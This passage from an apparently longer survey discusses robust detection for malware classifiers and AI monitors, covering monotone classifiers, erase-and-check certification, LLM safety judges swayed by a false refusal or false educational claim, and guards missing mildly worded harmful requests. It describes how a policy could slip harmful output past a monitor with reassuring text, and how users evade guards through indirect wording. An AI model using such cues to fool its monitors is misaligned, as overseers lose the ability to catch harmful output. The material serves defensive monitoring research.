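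Detection is robust if no allowed change lowers any feature and raising a feature never lowers the classifier's score, meaning that both the features and the classifier are monotone. If allowed changes turn program P into P′, written P ≤ P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and therefore f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). So if the original program's score reached the threshold τ, the altered program's score does too.

Some features don't meet the condition that added code can only raise their values. An attacker who adds harmless code to a program can't reduce its number of suspicious function calls, but can lower the proportion of calls that are suspicious. Gimenez and colleagues tested several classifiers on a standard feature set that contains many such proportions, using eight automated attacks on 200 detected malware samples. The monotone neural network withstood the attacks on 71.5% of the samples, compared with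 82.0% for an ordinary network.

They then replaced the standard set with 40 features chosen because attackers would find them hard to lower. Both the monotone network and the ordinary network now withstood every attack, and the ordinary network had a much higher AUROC (0.90 compared with 0.69). A random forest, another standard classifier, reached 0.95 and withstood 98.5% of attacks. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the choice of features. Monotonicity also protects against attacks that nobody has tried, but a test with eight attacks can't measure that protection.

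Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on transformed features. For example, the only transformed feature could be the detector's own verdict, 1 for "flag" and 0 for "pass". Because the detector is robust, no allowed change can lower this feature from 1 to 0, and a classifier that flags a program when the feature is 1 is monotone. So in principle, a developer who insists on a monotone classifier doesn't rule out any robust detector. But this construction requires a robust detector, so it doesn't help anyone find good features.

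The ERDALT system tries to learn features that an attacker can't lower, using examples of attacks. If an attacker swaps one system function for an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same, so a monotone classifier can safely use the sum. ERDALT learns combinations of this kind. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 and withstood attacks on 96% of samples. Its guarantee holds only if the training examples cover every kind of change the attacker can make.

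The theorem, too, protects only against the changes on the list. If an attacker can remove or disguise the malicious features, the features are no longer monotone and the guarantee no longer holds. Malware authors often compress or encrypt a whole program to hide its contents, and Herzog and colleagues exclude such disguises from their guarantee, along with the removal of malicious features. The theorem also doesn't cover malware that the detector misses in the first place, so even a detector that labels every file safe satisfies the definition.

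Adding content to a file can also remove evidence that a detector relies on. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained a version of MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes, so that its weights could never be negative. This should have made it impossible to evade detection by adding content, yet 0.6% of malicious files still got through. MalConv pads every file to a fixed length, and the network had learned to treat the padding as slight evidence of malware, probably because the malicious files in its training data were shorter on average. Content added to a short file replaced some of the padding and so lowered the file's malware score. A monitor with a fixed input length could fail in a similar way if added text pushed the incriminating part of a transcript out of its input.

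### The price of ignoring harmless evidence

A monotone detector can't count anything in a program's favour if an attacker could add it. Suppose a piece of ransomware and a backup program both read and rewrite most of the files on a disk, and the backup program also has a settings menu and a help page. The backup program then has every feature of the ransomware and a few more, so a monotone detector must rate it at least as suspicious. It can't flag the ransomware without also flagging the backup program.

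A monotone monitor also can't treat a missing help page as suspicious, because adding one would then lower the score. In the earlier worked example, it would have to ignore the cue whether present or absent.

This problem is less common when the detector uses more features, because a harmless app is then less likely to have every feature a malicious one has. Herzog and colleagues estimate that 32% of the malware in their data could not be separated from some harmless app in this way when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features. The figure fell to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% when the detector used every feature.

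Fleshman and colleagues made an early measurement of how much accuracy networks lose under a non-negative constraint. For MalConv, the constraint reduced evasion from 95.4% to 0.6% and accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4%. Nearly all the loss was in recall, which fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while precision hardly changed. On two collections of email, the constraint reduced evasion from 100% to zero, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on one and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the other.

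Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, compared an ordinary classifier with a monotone one on 1.1 million Windows programs, at a fixed false positive rate of about 1%. The ordinary classifier detected 74.6% of malware and the monotone one 61.9%. They call this loss of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It reflects both the switch to a monotone classifier and the removal of about half of the 200,000 features, including those that an attacker could easily raise or lower.

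The comparison by Herzog and colleagues covers more designs. It uses 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malware. Each detector was trained on the first year of data and then received 400 new labels a month. The table gives results for the last 30 months. Evasion is the share of detected malware that the strongest attack got past the detector, averaged over time.

| Detector | F1 without attack | Evasion |
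|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, only the output layer non-negative | 17.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, every layer non-negative | 13.1 | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees (LightGBM) | 38.1 | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% |
| Set model with maxima, unconstrained | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% |

The second row shows that a partial constraint can greatly reduce detection performance without protecting the model, because added features can still cancel evidence before it reaches the output layer. Making every layer of DeepDrebin non-negative stopped the attacks but reduced its F1 by 65%. MalSets lost only 20% relative to its unconstrained version and still slightly outperformed the original DeepDrebin. MalSets needs a constraint only on the last step, which leaves the earlier layers unconstrained, and its text encoder can read features that first appeared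 after training. F1 measures performance at a single threshold, so these figures don't show recall at a fixed low false positive rate.

Whether the constraint in MalSets is worth the lost accuracy depends on how common attacks are and how quickly labels arrive. In another test, the attacker altered every malicious app, and each month analysts labelled the 400 apps the detector was least certain about. Retraining on these labels reduced evasion of the unconstrained set model to 24.5%. Its F1 was 36.7, about two points below MalSets, which stayed at 38.4. Without attacks, the unconstrained model had led by about ten points. When the attacker made further additions so that altered apps would look too safe for analysts to select, the unconstrained model's F1 fell to 30.3.

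### Ways to reduce the price

A developer can keep some evidence of harmlessness if attackers can't produce it. Incer and colleagues did this with digital signatures, which show that a known company has vouched for a program. They reversed the feature so that it equals 1 when a given trusted company has *not* signed the program. An attacker can remove a signature, which raises the program's malware score, but can't easily obtain one. For an AI monitor, the equivalent might be a test result recorded by the operator's own system rather than the agent's claim that the tests passed.

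This depends on the evidence being as hard to forge as the developer believes. Incer and colleagues accepted only signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their training data, and they checked the list by hand. A looser rule would have been risky. Microsoft describes attackers who impersonated legitimate businesses to get trusted certificates and then signed malware with them. The monotone models in its Defender antivirus ignore certificates for this reason.

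Another option is to run a monotone detector beside an ordinary one and flag whatever either of them flags. Incer and colleagues combined a monotone classifier that detected 56% of malware with an ordinary one that detected 69%, using stricter thresholds to keep the overall false positive rate near 1%. Together they detected 73%, compared with 74% for the ordinary classifier alone at that rate. An attacker who only adds content can still evade detection for the 17% of malware that only the ordinary classifier caught, but not for the 56% that the monotone one caught.

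Microsoft has used this approach since late 2018, though it combines the models' outputs with another classifier instead of a simple either-or rule. It reports that the monotone models detect less malware than the ordinary ones but catch some that the ordinary ones miss. One monotone model alone blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

A developer can also settle for a narrower guarantee. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to withstand insertions and deletions within a limited number of sections of a PDF file. They verified mathematically, without relying on sample attacks, that it did so for an average of 92.27% of malicious test files across three such robustness properties. The network was still 99.74% accurate. Its false positive rate was low, at 0.56%, but several times the rate of under 0.1% that they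 give for earlier classifiers. Unlike a monotone score, this guarantee covers some deletions, but it does not hold if the attacker changes more of the file than it allows.

### Text whose meaning depends on its context

A malware detector can treat each permission as a separate piece of evidence. Sentences are harder to separate, because added text can change what earlier text means. "I will poison the well" is a threat, unless the next words are "said the villain in chapter three". A monitor that scores each sentence separately and keeps the highest score will miss that context and flag the novel. It can also miss harm that no single sentence contains. If an agent copies a password file to a temporary folder and later uploads the folder, each step might look ordinary by itself.

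Longer harmless records also tend to have higher maximum scores, because each additional line is another chance for a high score by mistake. To limit false alarms, the operator then has to raise the threshold, which lowers recall.

Herzog and colleagues note that an earlier spam defence scored each segment of a message separately, but words added to a segment could still lower that segment's score. Similarly, a policy could mislead a monitor that scores each sentence separately by putting its reassurance in the same sentence as the harmful content.

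A monitor can keep some context by scoring the whole record so far after each step and keeping the highest score. Reassurance added after the harmful step then can't lower the result, but earlier reassurance still can, because it appears in every version of the record that includes the harmful step.

### Checking a text with parts erased

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, offer a guarantee for text without scoring each sentence separately. Their method, erase-and-check, works with any filter that labels a prompt harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) erased, and flags the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. This amounts to taking the maximum of the filter's outputs over versions of the whole text.

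If someone adds at most d tokens to a harmful prompt P, one of the erased versions is P itself. So if the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags the altered prompt as well, whatever the added tokens are. For an addition α at the end of the prompt, Kumar and colleagues write this as

E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[is-harmful(P)] for every α of at most d tokens

where each function equals 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and E is the average over a set of harmful prompts. In other words, recall under attack is at least as high as the filter's recall on unaltered prompts. An operator can measure this without simulating any attack. Kumar and colleagues obtained 92% on 520 harmful prompts when the language model Llama 2 served as the filter, and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained for the task.

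These percentages depend on the prompts and could be much lower for indirectly worded requests like Karne's. Erase-and-check guarantees that additions won't make the filter worse, but the filter may have been poor to begin with.

The computing cost depends on where the added text might be. For a text of 100 tokens and an addition of up to 20, the approximate number of erased versions is:

| Possible position of the added text | Growth with text length n and limit d | Versions to check |
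|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 20 |
| One block anywhere | n × d | 2,000 |
| Scattered tokens | n^d | more than 10^20 |

With DistilBERT, checking for a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.30 seconds per prompt. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. A reassuring sentence is usually a single block, so the guarantee for single blocks would often be enough for a short text. But an agent's transcript might contain 10,000 tokens, and searching it for a block of up to 50 tokens would need about 500,000 checks.

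More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. Both filters still labelled at least 97% of harmless prompts correctly when the method erased only from the end. When it erased blocks anywhere, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster, but DistilBERT's stayed above 98%. Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT on harmless prompts with parts erased, so it had learned that such fragments are usually safe.

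This training can't remove the underlying conflict. The phrase "said the villain in chapter three" is short enough to erase, and erasing it leaves only the threat for the filter to check. Erase-and-check therefore has the same kind of drawback as a monotone score, because no short passage can make a harmful-looking text acceptable. The false alarm rates in these tests were low, but ChatGPT had generated the harmless prompts, and a service that handles fiction, news or security work might encounter many more such conflicts.

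Operators who don't need a guarantee can save most of the computation. A version that checked a random 30% of the erased texts caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. Without any erasing, the same filter caught none of the prompts with 20 added tokens.

The guarantee also assumes that removing the added text leaves the harmful request intact. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, point out that the guarantee doesn't apply when the harmful meaning is spread through the whole text. Similarly, the theorem for monotone detectors doesn't cover disguised malware.

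Other certificates cover different changes or rest on different assumptions. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives SmoothLLM a probabilistic guarantee. It assumes that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the added text have changed. An operator has to estimate ε from example attacks, so the guarantee might not hold for a new kind of attack. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies text classifiers against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. It mentions only one earlier method that made progress on insertions and deletions in text.

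A strict guarantee may suit an AI agent's record of actions better than its prose. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies such a guarantee to execution logs, which list what a program does as it runs. Adding lines to the log can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it, even if the added activity looks harmless. A monitor could score an agent's commands this way, have a language model score the full transcript, and flag the record if either score is too high. Reassuring content in the commands couldn't lower the monotonic score, but neither could real evidence of safety, such as a command that restores a file the agent had deleted.

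## Safety judges that preferred a harmful answer with an apology

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that most of the judges they tested rated an answer that declined a harmful request and then fulfilled it as safer than the same answer without the refusal. A spam filter that adds up words cannot tell that a friendly word is irrelevant, but a language model that reads the whole answer should be able to recognize that the refusal is false.

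The study tested 11 judges from five model families: Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral. Each judge saw a request with two answers and had to pick the safer one or call a tie. Developers use such comparisons to rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins. Some also use the comparisons as a reward in training.

Specialists in safety annotation wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Several models answered the prompts, and their answers were grouped into 2,303 pairs. Two experts labelled each pair in the child-abuse category, which makes up half of the total, and agreed on 97% of them. Three people labelled each pair in the other categories.

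Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then varied five features that have nothing to do with safety. The first, which they call an apology, is a refusal, one fixed sentence placed before an otherwise unchanged answer. The second is an attribution to respected sources, with a made-up reference, and the third is a closing offer of further help. The fourth is length, which they increased by having a language model reword the answer without adding information. The fifth is the order in which the judge sees the two answers.

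Refusals often contain an apology, so most apologies in a collection of model answers appear in the safe ones. Some evaluation methods build this link into their labels. One measure in *SafeSteer* (2026), for example, counts a response as a refusal if it contains an apologetic phrase. The cited sources and the offer of help are also linked to safety, since safe answers about misinformation often cite sources and refusals often end by offering help with something else. A judge could have learned these cues from its training data, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant didn't examine that data, so this explanation is unproven.

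### The tie test and the win-rate test

In the first test, the judge compares an answer with a copy of itself that has the feature added. The two are equally safe, so the judge should call a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy wins minus the percentage it loses. If it wins 60 of 100 comparisons, loses 10 and ties 30, the score is +50. A score of zero can mean that the judge called every comparison a tie or that it picked each version equally often.

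The second test is closer to how developers use judges. It uses the original pairs, in which two different models answered the same request. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the feature to all of one model's answers, measured how far that model's win rate moved, did the same for the other model and averaged the two shifts. Repeating a comparison unchanged moved win rates by at most 0.6 points. For every feature except position, they ran both tests with the answers in both orders, so that a preference for the first or second answer would cancel out.

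The table gives the main results in percentage points. For position, a positive number means that the judge favoured the first answer.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Apology, tie test | Apology, win-rate test | Authority, win-rate test | Position, win-rate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 | 0 | +18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | +48 | +12 | −1 | +4 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 | −1 | +13 |
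| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | +39 | +1 | −5 | −12 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 65% | +40 | +5 | −5 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 | +4 | 0 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67 | +10 | −5 | −29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 | −3 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 | −7 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | +76 | +12 | −5 | −23 |

Nine of the 11 judges strongly preferred the apologetic copy in the tie test. GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time, scoring 97 (98 in the study's text). In the win-rate test, the apology raised a model's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points with five judges. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a model that had won 45% of its comparisons would be expected to win 60% after adding a one-sentence apology to every answer. Command R had the opposite fault and penalised the apology in both tests.

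No judge favoured answers with fake authority in the win-rate test, and seven judges penalised them by 3 points or more. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant do not settle on a reason. Length and the offer of help changed win rates by at most about 2 points. In the tie test, most judges that reacted to length preferred the shorter version, by up to 25 points. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which studied general answer quality, however, found that three judges preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was almost neutral.

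The order of the two answers had the largest effect on win rates, up to 29 points. But a policy can't control where its answer appears, and an operator can cancel the effect by judging each pair in both orders. Apologies are the more serious problem for a monitor because a policy can add one to any answer, and judging both orders doesn't remove the effect.

### Larger judges and judges that agree with people

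Larger judges were not reliably more robust. In four of the five families, the apology changed the smaller judge's win rates more than the larger one's. But position affected the smaller Llama, Command R and Mistral judges less than their larger counterparts.

Agreement with human labels was also a poor predictor of how much the apology shifted a judge. Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement, yet the apology hardly affected it, while GPT-4o agreed with people more often and shifted by 13 points. Across all 11 judges, the correlation between agreement and the size of the shift is only about 0.15. The agreement figures may be somewhat low regardless of the judges' ability, because when both answers were equally safe, the instructions encouraged people to choose the better-written one but told the judges to call a tie.

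*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) appears to contradict this. Among eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark for judging how well answers follow instructions, the more accurate ones were much less likely to change their verdict when the answers swapped places (a correlation of −0.957). But when the order is random, position is unrelated to which answer is right, so a judge that relies on it loses accuracy. Relying on apologies can instead raise a judge's accuracy, like that of the monitor in the earlier worked example, so an accuracy score might not reveal that reliance.

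### Comparing nearly identical answers

The scores in the tie test may overstate how strongly the judges prefer one answer. When two answers differ only in one sentence, a judge that rarely calls a tie can base its choice only on that sentence, so even a very weak preference could decide every comparison.

Judges are reluctant to call a tie when they compare answers directly. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four judges pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well but differed in style. The judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored each one separately. In a test on ordinary conversations, making the losing answer more assertive, wordy or flattering reversed about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores.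 In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges also kept picking winners between answers whose average scores differed by less than 0.4 on a ten-point scale.

So the tie test can't show how many harmful answers an apology would get past a monitor. But forced choices don't explain the whole result. GPT-4o scored +83 for the apology and 0 for the offer of help, though each adds a sentence to an otherwise identical answer. The judge was responding to what the apology said, not just to the extra text.

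The win-rate test addresses the objection more directly because it compares answers that come from different models and differ in content. The apology still shifted win rates by more than 2 points for nine judges. This effect is much smaller than in the tie test but well above the variation between repeated runs. Near-identical answers also don't exaggerate every bias. With GPT-4o mini, position scored only +1 in the tie test but shifted win rates by 23 points.

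A shift in win rate doesn't show which verdicts changed, and most may have been close calls. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that most cues mainly reversed low-confidence verdicts in a newer kind of judge, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. If the same holds for apologies, they would distort rankings of similar models more than they would help a blatantly harmful answer. To find out, a tester has to show the judge one answer at a time and ask for a verdict.

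### Judges in 2026

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Style Over Substance*. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals that four older models had given to jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They added fixed text before or after each reply and checked whether the judge's verdict changed, counting only replies that the judge had classified correctly without the addition. To measure noise, they scored most replies three times and recorded how often the three verdicts were not unanimous.

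Each judge correctly flagged some harmful replies, and the table shows the share of these that it passed after one of two additions. One was a refusal followed by a claim that the rest of the reply was hypothetical. The other was a false statement that the material was for a course.

| Judge | False refusal | False educational purpose | Inconsistent on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
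| GPT-4o mini, content-only prompt | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% (altered replies) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o mini is the only judge in both studies, and its result shows that a false refusal can change a verdict of "unsafe" even when the judge sees only one answer. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b were both built for moderation, yet one passed about an eighth of the harmful replies that claimed a false educational purpose and the other passed almost none. The remaining judges' verdicts barely changed, or changed no more than they did when the judging was repeated.

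The false refusal worked best on prose. It reversed 46% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 correct verdicts on malware and hacking. Added text sometimes had the opposite effect. A disclaimer led Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch ten harmful replies that it had missed before.

Some of these additions change what the reply claims, so they are arguably more than a matter of style. Zhou and colleagues therefore separated them from comments that add no new claim, such as disclaimers and moral reflections. On average, the comments without new claims changed 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Additions with new claims changed about three times as many. Both kinds leave the harmful text in place, so a monitor that passes the reply is wrong either way, but false claims mislead monitors more often than a polite tone does.

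The tests differ too much to show that judges have largely overcome the problem since 2024. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had judges compare pairs of answers, while Zhou and colleagues asked for single verdicts and used a refusal with an extra hypothetical framing. Zhou and colleagues also had no neutral text of the same length as a control, and their language-model judges were small or mid-sized. Their results do show that a judge can be nearly immune to these particular additions, but that an operator can't assume this of any given judge.

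Since 2024, judges have improved most clearly at ignoring the order of the answers. Lukassen and colleagues compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026 on general answer quality, and the newer ones hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. All eight of the cheaper judges that return probabilities still changed theirs. These judges were also very sensitive to tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical one's accuracy from 99% to 42%. An operator who switches to such a judge to save money could bring back the sensitivity to answer order that newer language models have mostly lost.

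A small effect should also be compared with how often the same judge changes its verdicts anyway. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models on items chosen because judges were likely to be uncertain about them. The models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the question, added random characters to the instructions or swapped the order of two arguments.

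A judge that rarely changes its verdicts may still have poor judgement. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges translations of the same answers. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time. But it put nearly every answer in the same category, so its consistency was only 0.09 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem on harmful replies by counting only those the judge had initially flagged.

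Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant inserted the cues themselves, as did Zhou and colleagues, so neither study shows a policy using them to get past a judge. But models do produce misleading refusals without researchers inserting the cues. People checked 100 of the changed verdicts in the 2026 study and confirmed 90 as the judge's errors. In the other ten, the original benchmark had labelled the replies as refusals, but the checkers found usable harmful content in them, typically presented as role-play. The models had produced these replies under attack, and nothing suggests that they were trying to mislead a judge.

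### Panels of judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant propose using a panel of judges that decides by majority vote. They tested one panel of the larger judges, one of the smaller judges, and a third made up of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they selected for agreement with humans, robustness and opposing biases. The third panel was the most robust and agreed with humans on 70% of pairs, one percentage point below the best single judge. The apology and the position of the answers still affected its judgments.

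The panel members' scores suggest why the apology still worked. Llama 3 70B favoured the first answer by 18 points and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second by 16, so their position biases tended to cancel. But both favoured the apology, and their two votes made a majority on the panel of three. Command R was the only judge that clearly penalised apologies, and it had the joint lowest agreement with humans. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also chose the panel using results from the same data they tested it on, so it might do worse on new data.

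Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0), but as only one if their errors always coincide (φ = 1). Kohli tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never bring the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others.

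Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors. Neither study used safety data. But nine of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's 11 judges preferred the answer with the apology, so most panels drawn from those 11 would too.

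Asking a single judge repeatedly helps even less. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o mini, the share of harmful replies that passed with the false refusal fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

A panel is more useful for finding doubtful cases. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the panel's majority was the best inexpensive predictor of which verdicts would change under pressure, so an operator could send split decisions to a human. This wouldn't catch errors caused by a cue that sways every member, since the panel would be unanimous. Even without planted cues, Kohli's nine judges were right on only 90.9% of the items they all agreed on.

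### Telling the judge to grade only the content

In the test by Zhou and colleagues, changing the judge's instructions reduced the effect of the false refusal more than using a panel did, and it requires no extra judges. In their first prompt, they had already told GPT-4o mini to disregard tone and to flag a reply that refuses and then gives harmful detail. A shorter prompt to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content cut the effect from 19.9% to 1.7%. The shorter prompt may slightly increase false positives. When genuine refusals ended with a lecture about danger, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of them with the shorter prompt and 0.4% with the longer one, a difference of only a few replies.

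However, small changes in wording can also affect a judge's verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the safety policy given to judges of AI agents without changing its meaning. In four small judges, this reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs. The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no reversals beyond that variation. An operator who edits a small judge's prompt should therefore repeat the insertion test, even if the edit looks harmless.

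Instructions also have less influence when they conflict with what a judge learned in training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, including Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2026) tested 13 judges with altered definitions of safety, and the judges largely kept applying their existing standards of what is unsafe. The content-only prompt may have worked because it asked for a standard that GPT-4o mini had already learned. An operator with unusual rules, such as a ban on any mention of alcohol, can't count on the same success.

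The judge's explanations are a poor check on whether new instructions have worked. *The Judge Who Never Admits* found that judges often changed their verdicts in response to superficial labels without mentioning the labels in their explanations. A judge could therefore keep favouring apologies while citing only content as its reason for each verdict.

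## Safety guards that judged a request by its tone

Some monitors screen a user's request before the policy answers it, and they can treat mild wording as a sign that the request is harmless. Karne measured this with the 647 harmful requests mentioned earlier, each worded in three ways.

Unlike an apology, mild wording runs through the whole request, so a tester has to rewrite the text rather than insert a phrase. It also comes from the user rather than the policy. The study can therefore show that monitors rely on tone and that a user could get past them by phrasing a request mildly. It would take a similar test on outputs to show whether a policy could do the same by describing its own harmful output mildly, and whether any policy does.

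### Three wordings of one request

The requests came from three public collections of harmful prompts, and each had three versions. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without any softening. All but 14 of the original requests were direct or blunt. Karne kept each original as the version it matched and had a language model write the other two. Two judge models checked that the three versions made the same request and differed enough in explicitness.

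Two people then checked 100 of these sets. They judged that the three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, respectively, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they ranked all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of the sets, where guessing would give 17%. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore much more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

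Length doesn't explain the results below. The direct versions had a median length of 20 tokens, the blunt ones 32, and the indirect ones 46. Every monitor flagged the blunt versions most, but if length alone drove the scores, their flag rate would fall between the other two.

Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, and counted a request as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt form of 344 requests but answered a milder form.

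A milder request might ask for something less harmful, so answering it might not be a mistake. To test this, Karne graded the answers against the original requests. For 86% of the 344 requests, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Human checkers rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful.

However, a guard's only input is the request, and people with innocent aims may well use indirect wording more often than people with harmful ones. If so, a lower suspicion score for indirect wording could be correct until people start choosing their wording to get past the guard, as with the cue in the earlier worked example.

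### Recall on the requests that the model answers

Karne tested four guards and three monitors that read Gemma's activations. Two of these monitors were probes, and the third, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. At its threshold, each monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests got past the monitor in a wording that Gemma answered.

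| Monitor | Flagged: indirect | Flagged: direct | Flagged: blunt | Recall on indirect requests Gemma refused | Recall on indirect requests Gemma answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
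| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Ordinary benchmarks give a monitor equal credit for every harmful request it flags. Karne argues that flagging a request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway, so testers should report recall separately for the requests that the model answers. Llama Guard 3 flags 94% of blunt requests, nearly all of which Gemma refuses, but only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the gap between refused and answered requests is small when the requests are indirect, but it flags 78% of the direct requests that Gemma refuses and only 39% of those that Gemma answers.

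The gap could arise because Gemma answers less serious requests than it refuses. Karne checked this by sorting the requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four guards together caught refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones. With Qwen3-32B as the model, this ratio on indirect requests ranged from 1.0 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 3.4 for Llama Guard 3.

Looser thresholds helped some guards much more than others. At a false positive rate of 10%, the four guards still missed an average of 37% of the 344 requests, but WildGuard missed 39 (11%).

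A guard's recall on answered requests depends on both the guard and the model it monitors, so an operator has to measure it again after changing the model. Flags on refused requests can also be useful. A request that a model refuses eight times might succeed on a later attempt, and repeated flags can help an operator identify a user who keeps trying.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compare monitors with refusal directly. They treat the model's refusal as a detector, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses. If the model refuses a share r of harmful prompts, the monitor's gain in recall over refusal is

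gain = (1 − r) · (recall on answered prompts) − r · (1 − recall on refused prompts)

Only the first term can be positive, so any gain must come from harmful prompts that the model answered. Suppose a model refuses 30% of harmful prompts and a monitor catches 90% of the refused ones. The monitor then has to catch 4.3% of the answered prompts to match the model's refusals.

Across 15 models, monitors that read activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models themselves refused 32%. But these monitors' scores followed each model's own decision to refuse, so a monitor can look accurate because it repeats the decision it should be checking. Part of the gain also came from refusals that Mishra and colleagues had counted as answers, because their labelling looked for set phrases. Monitors that read activations at the end of the user's request depended less on the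 model's decision, but they caught fewer harmful prompts than the models refused.

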